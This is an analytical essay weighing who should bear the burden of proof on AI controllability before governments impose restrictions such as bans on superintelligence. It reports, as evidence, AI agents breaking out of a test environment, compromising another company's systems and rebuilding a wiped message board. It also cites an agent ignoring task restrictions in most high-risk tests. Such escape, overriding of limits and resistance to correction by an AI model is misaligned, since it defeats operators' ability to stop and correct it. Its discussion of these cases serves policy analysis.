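# The Burden of Proof on AI Controllability Before Binding Restrictions

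## What a burden of proof decides when AI control is uncertain

A burden of proof is a rule about who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. In AI policy, the question is controllability, meaning whether people can direct, correct, stop and replace AI systems, even when the systems would otherwise act differently. The question is hardest for superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has shown whether people could control such systems. Governments still have to choose whether to impose binding restrictions, which are enforceable legal limits on developing or releasing AI, and doing nothing is one of the choices. Some people think developers should have to demonstrate control before they go ahead. Others think whoever wants a restriction should first demonstrate the danger, and a third group would shift the burden as evidence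 arrives.

The question became pressing in September 2026, when the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that month, assessing an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, used "loss of control" for any situation where people have no reliable way to direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. It did not predict a severe case, but it also did not treat that uncertainty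 as evidence that the systems would stay controllable. A government that receives such an assessment still has to decide what to do, and its decision will follow some rule for handling doubt, written or unwritten.

### Four questions that pass for one

Arguments over who has the burden of proof usually involve several questions at once: who must produce evidence (the burden of production), who loses if the evidence leaves the matter in doubt (the burden of proof), how strong the evidence must be (the standard of proof), and what developers may do in the meantime (the default). Legal usage can blur the first two. Black's Law Dictionary, which the New York Courts quote in *What is burden of proof?*, uses "burden of proof" for both the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if doubt remains. Lawyers call the risk of losing alone the burden of persuasion, and this is the sense that matters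 when the evidence is inconclusive.

A murder trial shows how the four differ. Suppose the defendant admits the killing and pleads self-defence. The prosecution has to produce evidence of the killing and the intent, but, as Prakken and Sartor explain in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, it isn't expected to anticipate every excuse, so the defence must produce at least a little evidence of self-defence. Under Australian federal law, according to the Attorney-General's Department's guide *Part 2.6 Proof of criminal responsibility*, the defendant can do this by pointing to material in the prosecution's own case. Once the defence has raised the issue, the prosecution must persuade the jury beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did not act in self-defence, and a jury still in doubt must acquit. A judge decides separately whether the defendant spends the months before the verdict in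 a cell or at home on bail, and that decision depends on other grounds, such as the risk of flight, because the presumption of innocence does not settle it.

The burden of proof for the same blow can differ between criminal and civil courts. When the injured person sues for damages in England, the defendant must prove self-defence. *Self-defence*, in Litigation Letter, reported this rule from a claim against the Chief Constable of Sussex. Each allocation reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse, and convicting an innocent person is worse than leaving someone without compensation.

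An AI law could divide things in the same way. It might oblige developers to hand over their test results and incident records, and still require the government to prove danger before it could stop a release. There is a practical reason to consider that split, which is that the developers hold most of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing as a researcher at the evaluator METR, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent, and finds the companies' claims about it too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. What she thinks is most needed is the production of far more concrete evidence, by the companies and by outside investigators who publish what they find. One can accept all of that and still hold either view about who should lose in doubt. (Cotra also expects that the industry will probably need common technical standards with uniform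 enforcement, but that is a separate claim.)

A burden can "shift" without any change in the law. Prakken and Sartor describe a tactical burden, which is the pressure on whichever side would probably lose if no more evidence were presented. No law assigns this burden, and it can pass back and forth repeatedly in one trial. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had more to explain, so a tactical burden had moved to it. But whether a regulator could block its next model without further proof still depended on the law, which the breach did not change. The burden of proof itself moves only when someone changes the rule, or when a finding or event triggers a stricter rule that was written in beforehand.

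### What a claim of controllability is about

Operators may be able to direct, correct, stop or replace an AI system without being able to do all four. Directing a system means getting it to pursue the task its operators set, within the limits they set. Correcting it means changing its behaviour after a fault so that the change lasts. Stopping it means halting it while halting still helps, and replacing it means withdrawing it and putting another system, or people, in its place. During the OpenAI incident, the company was able to interrupt its agents' activity well before it had corrected it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

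The awkward clause in the definition covers systems that would act otherwise. Operators learn very little when an agent obeys an instruction to do what it was going to do anyway. The central distinction in *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) is between alignment and controllability. An AI system may be aligned, meaning that it generally follows human preferences, and still not yield when an operator countermands it in the middle of a task. The paper calls a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it with explicit signals while it runs, and if it keeps its ordinary usefulness when no such signal is present. The last condition keeps the problem from being trivial, since a system that does nothing would otherwise count as perfectly controllable.

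Their experiment also shows why "is AI controllable?" has no answer as it stands. They gave 900 high-risk tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Each task came with a restriction the agent was supposed to respect, and in 63% of them it went ahead anyway. Two sets of publicly available safety add-ons lowered that rate to 58% and 59%. Without add-ons, the rate ranged from a little over 60% when the task was to extract hidden instructions to 93% when it was to gather information about internal systems. The researchers chose tasks that would provoke failures, so these figures aren't rates for everyday use. They apply only to this agent, with or without these add-ons, under this kind of pressure.

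A usable claim of controllability therefore has to name a class of systems (how capable, with what tools, how free to act alone) and the conditions under which people are supposed to control them. AI includes systems such as spam filters, which nobody proposes to restrict by treaty. Naming the class matters most when the systems do not exist yet. In its brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel pointed out that halting these agents did not prove that people could keep control of more capable ones. By the same reasoning, a breach under one company's safeguards does not prove that containing such agents is impossible.

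Control depends on people as well as technology. Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control, whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A laboratory could prove that its off switch works without showing that anyone would be willing to use it while competitors continued development. Control may also depend on timing. In *Q&A*, the think tank IST (2026) describes loss of control as models diverging from authorised constraints so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. On that wording, an operator who can stop the system only after the damage is done has already lost control of it. A law that uses the term would have to say whether control means being able to stop the system or being able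 to prevent the harm.

### Control shown, loss of control shown, neither shown

For any given class of systems and set of conditions, the evidence may show that people can control the systems, that they cannot, or neither. Few people would want to restrict AI on this ground if the evidence showed control, and few would want to go ahead if it showed that control would fail. The dispute is therefore about the third case, and the burden of proof applies there, when people must make a decision while still in doubt.

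Courts accept that a disputed question may remain undecided. In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)* (1985), the House of Lords considered an insurance claim for a lost ship after the lower courts had found for the owners. It ruled for the insurers. It held that a judge need not make a finding either way and can instead decide that the party with the burden of proof has failed to meet it, though "no judge likes to decide cases on burden of proof". According to the legal database Casemine's summary, a court need not pick the least improbable explanation when every explanation is improbable or unproven. The same approach would help in arguments about AI, where each side tends to treat weaknesses in the other's case as proof of its own.

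How much falls into the third state depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that people could control some class of systems (an invented figure, since the panel gave no probability). If developers must show control to a standard of 95%, they fail, and the restriction stands. If the advocates of restriction must show to the same standard that control would break down, they also fail, and the systems go ahead. The results differ only because the burden of proof has moved. If the standard is instead "more likely than not", the developers succeed, the advocates of restriction still fail, and the systems go ahead under either rule. A low standard therefore leaves hardly anything in the third state, while a very high one puts nearly everything about future AI there.

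The analogy with courts is limited because a trial ends in a judgment once the evidence closes, whereas nobody can say when the evidence on superintelligence will close. So the default may govern for years, as a verdict would, and may become permanent by accident. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that where a decision cannot be reversed, control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it beforehand. Permission to release a system is therefore not provisional if the release cannot be undone. A provisional ban would also become permanent if nobody could gather the evidence for lifting it without building the systems it forbids.

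### From reporting duties to a ban

What a government might do in the third state ranges from very little to a great deal.

| Restriction | What it requires of a developer | What the developer may do while control is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Disclose incidents, test results and safeguards | Build and release |
| Compulsory testing | Run set tests or admit outside testers | Release after the tests, unless the law also sets a pass mark |
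| Approval | Satisfy a regulator before release, or before training | Nothing beyond the stage that the regulator has approved |
| Capability limit | Stay below a stated level until stated safeguards are in place | Build and release below the limit |
| Ban | Refrain from building a class of systems | Nothing within that class |

The label on a restriction does not always show who bears the burden of proof. An approval scheme usually puts it on the developer. But if the law treated the regulator's silence as consent after, say, sixty days, the regulator would have to find a reason to object, and much of the burden would shift back to the government.

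Proposals span this range. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start below it, by asking laboratories to publish who inside them can stop a system. Next would come contracts that give an outsider that power, and then law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase. An agreement among companies is not a binding restriction, but a statute or treaty could use the same design. At the far end, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for prohibition.

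There is a good case for requiring stronger evidence for heavier restrictions. The law already requires more certainty when a mistaken judgment would do more harm to the person it is made against. To win money in a civil suit, a claimant needs to show only that the claim is more probable than not. An American state needs "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone indefinitely to a mental hospital, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A needless reporting duty wastes some staff time, but a ban that turned out to be unnecessary would forgo whatever the forbidden systems could have done for medicine or science, perhaps for decades. Lighter duties also generate evidence, which a government may need before it can justify anything heavier.

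But this reasoning considers only the harm of restricting AI that people could have controlled. Missing a real danger may do more harm, and a light restriction may do nothing to prevent that harm. Miotti wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot, which makes sense if the next failure might be irreversible. So a heavier restriction may call for stronger evidence if other things are equal, but much of the disagreement is about whether they are.

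Under a precautionary standard, possible serious harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved it. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, presents a mild and a strong version of this standard. Under the mild version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, from the Wingspread statement of the late 1990s, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Permissionless innovation is the opposite rule, under which new technology may go ahead unless someone shows that it causes serious harm. Neither precaution nor permissionless innovation specifies how strong the evidence must be, so two people who both favour precaution may disagree about nearly every AI system if one would accept a plausible case that the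 system can be controlled and the other wants near certainty.

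## The case that developers must show control first

The best-known version of this position is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and keep the system controllable, and until the public had given its "strong" buy-in. Under this rule, nobody may build superintelligence while the evidence that it can be done safely and controllably is inconclusive.

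The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports two of the best-known signatories. More than 800 people had signed by that day, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and tens of thousands followed. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and an adviser to the Pope. Few of them are experts on AI, so their signatures are evidence of how widely people share the worry but don't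 help establish whether control is possible.

The signatories also differ on how much developers would have to show. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the Statement as a demand for "adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear policy at the White House, says developers must know that the technology cannot escape human control before anyone releases it. An AI system could meet Russell's standard and fall far short of Bengio's, just as an airliner has adequate safety measures but can still harm people.

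The Statement does not define that standard. It leaves open whose consensus counts, on what evidence, and who would declare that scientists had reached it. Many AI researchers work for the companies that want to go ahead, and most outsiders cannot see those companies' evidence. "Public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, in one country or in all of them. It is also a little uncertain which AI would be prohibited. The text introducing the Statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while the press release requires only "most" of them. A sentence meant for so many people to sign cannot include much detail, but a government that adopted it would have to settle these questions, and its answers could make the prohibition easy or nearly impossible to lift.

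### Control as an unproved assumption

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, had already given the position a theoretical basis. He argues that computer scientists normally check that a problem doesn't belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it, but that AI safety researchers skipped this step. They assume that people can control highly capable machines, although to his knowledge nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this is possible in principle. His concern is the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable.

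Yampolskiy also argues that this case is unsolvable. If he is right, the evidence settles the question and it doesn't matter who bears the burden of proof. The argument for placing the burden on developers rests only on his weaker claim that nobody has established solvability, and he himself writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem with any confidence. He also quotes a good objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, which a single success would refute. That objection is a reason to keep looking for a method of control, but not to build the system before someone has found one.

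Programmers follow Yampolskiy's norm less strictly in practice than he suggests. They often write useful software for problems that have no general solution, handling only the cases they can. He replies that partial safety is not enough when human existence is at stake.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long studied the risks of superintelligence, makes the stronger claim that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that AI progress will not stop at the human level, because computers are faster than brains and much easier to enlarge. It argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethal.

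MIRI thinks the danger is already evident, so it would want a ban even if advocates of restriction had to prove their case. Its argument becomes one about the burden of proof only for readers who are half persuaded. They may find each step plausible without being sure of any, and think that a developer who wants to go ahead should have to show which step fails.

Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, sees no technical solution in sight. He set out his reasoning in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) in June 2026, three months before his call for prohibition in TIME. Engineers grow AI systems out of data and computing power instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers cannot see how they work. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside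 the models. That figure is a rough estimate, and people control plenty of things they don't understand, such as horses, though horses are less intelligent than their riders. Miotti's other point is harder to answer. If one scientist did find a method, nothing would oblige a rival company or country to use it, so a demonstration by one developer would not meet the burden of proof for the others.

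Governments could also reverse the burden for one model at a time, without prohibiting a whole class. If a company may release a new model unless outside testers find dangerous abilities, a hurried or badly funded test works in the company's favour. Under the reversed rule, the company has to supply evidence that the model is safe, and a government body reviews that evidence, much as drug regulators do. Some advocates want the evidence to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt. Critics reply that nobody knows what such evidence would look like, and that the rule would amount to a ban.

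### Why the burden should fall on developers

Advocates put the most emphasis on irreversibility. A government can later lift a mistaken ban, but a developer who mistakenly builds an uncontrollable system may not get the chance to correct the error. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Yampolskiy similarly argues that researchers may get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the worst.

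The power to restrict AI may not last either. According to Miotti, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the data centres that use them draw as much power as small cities, so satellites can find them. Within a few years, he warns, better algorithms and smaller hardware could put superintelligence within reach of groups that nobody can monitor. A government that waited for proof of danger might no longer be able to act once it had that proof. But restriction can also cause irreversible losses, since patients who die during a prohibition cannot benefit when the government lifts it.

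Developers also hold most of the evidence. That alone supports only a burden of production, but the argument is stronger for evidence that nobody has gathered yet. A company that wins when the evidence is inconclusive has little reason to look for bad news. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous, soon after the company said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of them. Bilge and Miotti are campaigners, and OpenAI may have moved the work elsewhere. Still, a company that stops looking for danger improves its legal position if the government must prove danger, but weakens it if the company must show control. A regulator could order particular tests instead, but it would need to know in advance which ones to ask for, and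 the developer usually knows that better.

Another argument is that people who create a risk for others, and expect to profit from it, should be responsible for it. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) objects that existing policy gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves victims with the difficult task of proving what harmed them. It calls for those responsible for an activity to vouch for its harmlessness beforehand and to pay for any damage afterwards. For most products, paying afterwards may be enough, because the threat of a lawsuit makes the manufacturer careful. It is not enough for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, or one too big for any company to pay for. In those cases, developers can only be held responsible in advance. The argument is weaker where other people also benefit, as they would from a new medicine, because a rule that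 stops the developer also denies them those benefits.

Another argument is about consent. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, says in the press release that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether this is acceptable. In a US poll that the institute published with the Statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the last figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because some of the 95% may have had no opinion or wanted only light rules.

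Public consent is a separate matter from control. The public could reject a superintelligence that every scientist thought controllable, perhaps to protect livelihoods, or accept one that nobody knew how to control. The argument from consent therefore supports a public veto more directly than a burden of proof about controllability. It also leaves open who speaks for the public. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked the government in September 2026 to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government, which was also elected, said this was not the right approach.

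### From Rio to Wingspread

The idea that doubt should count against a new activity comes from environmental policy. German officials used a form of it in the 1970s. In 1982, the UN's *World Charter for Nature* suggested that an activity should not proceed when people do not fully understand its possible adverse effects. Principle 15 of the UN's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a milder version.

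Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay "cost-effective measures", but it does not mention the burden of proof. A government could follow it to the letter and still require advocates of a restriction to show, though not with certainty, that the threat is serious and the measure worth its cost. Principle 16 says that polluters should in principle bear the cost of pollution, but that rule covers who pays for known damage, not which side must prove its case when nobody knows whether damage will occur.

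The reversal of the burden of proof came in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, as SEHN published it, calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established some causes and effects, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". "Threats of harm" are enough to justify these measures, whereas Principle 15 requires the threats to be serious or irreversible. The statement calls for an open and democratic process that examines the full range of alternatives, including no action, and does not prescribe a ban.

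The Statement on Superintelligence follows the Wingspread Statement on the burden of proof. It is stricter in one way, because it calls for a prohibition, but much narrower in scope. It covers a single class of AI that does not yet exist, while the Wingspread group wanted precaution in "all human endeavors".

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance. In the cases people argue about, every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid the activity, the regulation, and leaving things as they are. Sunstein does accept that regulators should not wait until harm is certain, and that even a small chance of disaster can justify spending money to prevent it, as with insurance.

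The same objection applies to a ban on superintelligence. Developers cannot show that they could control such a system, so strong precaution forbids them to build it. But the government cannot show that a ban would be harmless, so it would fail the standard it sets for developers. A ban might delay cures for diseases, or leave the field to a laboratory that ignores the law. Sunstein argues that people seldom notice this partly because they feel losses from something new more keenly than the loss of benefits they never had, and because they tend to look at one risk at a time. For example, people can picture a runaway machine more easily than a patient who dies because nobody invented the necessary drug.

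A defender could reply that a ban is not an "activity" in the Wingspread sense, so its proponents bear no burden of proof. That may resolve the problem with the wording, but it does not help the patient.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives a better reply in a 2006 paper, which *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses at length. Suppose option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody can say how likely any of these outcomes is. The maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, recommends B. Gardiner would apply the rule only under certain conditions, three of which he borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls. The chooser must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and must face outcomes on the risky option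 that one can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

These limits prevent much of the paralysis, which arises when any risk is enough to forbid an option. Under Gardiner's version, most risks are not enough. If the worst realistic result of a prohibition is slower progress in medicine, and the worst realistic result of building superintelligence is extinction, the rule recommends prohibition. It gives no such clear answer if the prohibition could also end in catastrophe.

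Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, takes up that difficulty in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He holds that a precaution must be proportionate, which partly means that the version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also recommend against it. If a speculative threat is enough to forbid superintelligence, then an equally speculative threat from the ban, such as driving the work into a secret military project, is enough to forbid the ban. The advocate has to demand better evidence of both threats and see whether only one meets the higher standard. If several measures pass this test, Steel prefers the one that does the least harm itself. An advocate of prohibition would therefore also have to explain why an alternative such as compulsory approval would not prevent the same disaster with less harm.

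Sunstein has moved some way towards this view. In *Maximin* (2020), he still calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulatory policy in general, but he finds it attractive under certain conditions, for instance when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

### Does superintelligence meet Gardiner's conditions?

AI probably meets Gardiner's condition that reliable probabilities be unavailable. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. Estimates that vary this much between occasions are not reliable in Gardiner's sense. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a prime example of a technology that justifies maximin. But he also argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying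 the probabilities of the steps leading to it: that someone builds superintelligence, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us. Maximin becomes less necessary as trust in such estimates grows. A reliable figure of 10% would call for an ordinary comparison of expected losses, which might well favour restriction anyway.

Extinction is an outcome that one can hardly accept, but whether it is realistic is more debatable. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in 2026 did not come close to threatening humanity, so the case that AI could cause extinction still depends on reasoning about systems that do not exist. Gardiner, however, asks only for a credible threat, and the extinction warnings from the heads of leading AI companies seem enough to meet that standard. Sunstein gives a reason for caution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case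 for worst-case reasoning, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power, but to Sunstein both examples now look badly out of date.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If avoiding a catastrophe meant giving up almost nothing, everyone would do it without needing a principle, and he thinks real disputes are rarely like that. Supporters of the Statement answer that they would give up only the benefits that superintelligence offers beyond those of the AI tools that would remain legal, and that those tools can do a great deal for health, energy and education. This answer fits poorly with the rest of their case, because a system powerful enough to overcome every government on Earth could presumably also cure diseases that lesser tools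 cannot.

Supporters of a prohibition have a better answer, which is that nobody can count on the benefits of a superintelligence that nobody can control. A prohibition would therefore only delay the benefits of a *controllable* one until someone shows how to control it. For climate change, Gardiner thought it enough that the cost of precaution was manageable and modest compared with the possible damage, even if it was not small in absolute terms. A society could probably manage a ten-year delay too, though some people would die who might have lived. A prohibition that nobody could ever satisfy would be different, because it would give up the benefits permanently.

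Whether the condition is met also depends on how much AI the restriction covers. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prohibit some things, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and use strong institutions to manage the powerful general systems that already exist. Gardiner's conditions support roughly that division. Many people rely on existing systems and would lose a good deal without them, and developers can test these systems. The reasoning that may justify prohibiting superintelligence therefore gives much less support to prohibiting all advanced AI.

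## The case that restrictions must wait for demonstrated danger

Permissionless innovation is the principle that new technology should be allowed until someone proves it harmful. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, applies it to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). Under this principle, people who want to stop developers must prove a risk rather than just describe it, and their analysis must also count what society would lose through the restriction. If the evidence about whether AI can be controlled is inconclusive, development continues.

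### What would override the default

Thierer makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life, for which he would accept the strictest controls. He thinks autonomous weapons pass this test and some police uses of algorithmic profiling may too. But he doesn't make clear how many of these features a harm needs. Losing control of a superintelligence would qualify if one is enough, because it would be irreversible, but not if all are required, because nobody has shown that it is highly probable.

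The example of weapons also suggests that the harm need not have happened yet. Thierer did not want governments to wait for autonomous weapons to cause a catastrophe, because he thought it obvious that unrestricted use would cause one. So in principle, someone could meet his burden of proof for superintelligence with a good enough argument.

For nearly everything else, he prefers remedies that apply after something goes wrong, such as lawsuits, product recalls and existing consumer protection law. A court dealing with an actual injury can find out what caused it, while a regulator writing rules in advance has to guess.

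The think tank ITIF (the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation) made a similar case in its 2019 report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. ITIF argued that governments should replace the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle". Because most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, governments should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. This presumption is sensible for a technology that nobody has examined closely. It is weaker when people have specific reasons to think a technology is unusual, because the fact that most innovations are beneficial and pose modest risks does not show that the same is true of superintelligence.

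The economist James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), defines the burden of proof more precisely, using the procedure that US agencies are already supposed to follow when they write regulations. An agency must first demonstrate that a problem exists, with evidence that it is serious or systemic and a supported theory of what causes it. Only then should the agency set a goal, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. To justify something as drastic as a ban on existential grounds, Broughel wants a demonstration that widespread and irreversible harm could occur and that it is relatively likely under certain conditions. This is a lower standard than "highly probable". MIRI would presumably say that its argument already meets it, but Broughel called the risk speculative and possibly benign. They therefore disagree partly about how strong the evidence is, and would still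 do so if they agreed about who has to supply it.

### Losses that nobody sees

Golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene for people who lack vitamin A, is a well-known example of Sunstein's point about unnoticed losses. Broughel cites some estimates that regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, causing many deaths in poor countries. The Wingspread rule doesn't require anyone to look for such losses before a restriction takes effect, but putting the burden of proof on the restriction's advocates does.

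ITIF lists ten drawbacks of precaution in AI, though several overlap, such as less innovation, fewer options and higher prices. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, makes a stronger argument. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would raise growth rates about tenfold or more, so AI would drive most innovation and most improvement in living standards. People who want to pause AI often say that they support technology in general and are making a single exception, but that exception would cover nearly all technological progress. The post compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880.

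The comparison with electricity favors the argument because we already know that electricity turned out well. The growth forecast also applies to AI that can do people's work in general, which is close to the kind of AI that people most doubt can be controlled. Still, the argument shows that a prohibition could do far more harm than holding back golden rice did, and that the harm would grow every year the prohibition lasted.

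### Rules written too early

Even developers often fail to foresee how their systems will go wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two examples. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on the diagnosis it was meant to predict. The developers of an early Bing chatbot apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and it behaved erratically in long ones.

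A regulator usually knows less than the developer and is likely to make worse decisions. Thierer expects early rules to forbid harmless things while missing harms that nobody anticipated. Such rules also tend to stay in place. He cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of US federal regulations. Broughel's example is the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI research. He says it relied on an assumption, backed by little evidence, that more computing power meant more danger.

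The same ignorance is a reason to distrust developers who say their systems are under control, since Epic's own tests misled the company. This ignorance counts most heavily against detailed technical rules. A government needs less knowledge to prohibit a class of systems, because it has to know where the class begins but not how to make anything in it safe. Legislators can keep rules from outliving their purpose by giving them an expiry date, which Broughel himself suggests for licensing schemes.

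### Learning safety by use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the theory behind this position in his book *Searching for Safety*. He argued that people become safer by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and correcting it. He called the alternative "trial without error," a rule that nobody may try anything until they know how it will turn out. Since they can't know that without trying, they can't do anything, and existing dangers persist because people forgo the new methods that would have reduced them.

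For AI, this means people learn to control a system partly by operating it, so a ban meant to last until someone shows the system can be controlled might never end. Thierer adds that each round of experience makes a technology cheaper and better. He cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who thinks regulation interrupted this process in nuclear power and advanced aviation.

The best evidence comes from computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how worms spread through the early internet and caused billions of dollars of damage. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Instead, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested programs automatically and got better at distributing repairs. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people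 for years, and anyone could download them, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did. For a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, but the approach worked because the sites recovered.

### Powers that governments keep

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson considers AI abnormal because it creates risks that its developers do not foresee, and he would let governments stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such powers would stay limited. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to keep adding controls,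 perhaps on openly published models, then on access to commercial ones, and eventually on what researchers may publish.

They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted its export, proposed that every system include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows that governments overreach but sometimes retreat. Broughel worries more that controls would benefit large companies, which can afford to comply with a licensing scheme and may welcome one that shuts out smaller competitors and free software.

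Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a sliding standard of proof. An intervention needs more justification if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens someone other than the person who causes the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They object less to voluntary testing before release, which the US administration also prefers.

A prohibition on superintelligence does better on this test than one might expect. It is certainly precautionary, but the test comes from a discussion of misuse, where restricting the developer prevents a crime by somebody else. If the danger is loss of control, the developer creates it. A statute debated by a parliament, or a treaty ratified by one, does not bypass anything. The worry about escalation is more serious, and Miotti's forecast supports it. If better algorithms and smaller hardware bring superintelligence within reach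 of small groups, a government could enforce a prohibition only by watching many more people.

### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal hardly believes him, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. Broughel thinks arguments about extinction can work the same way, making any cost seem justified if it removes even the slightest chance of human extinction.

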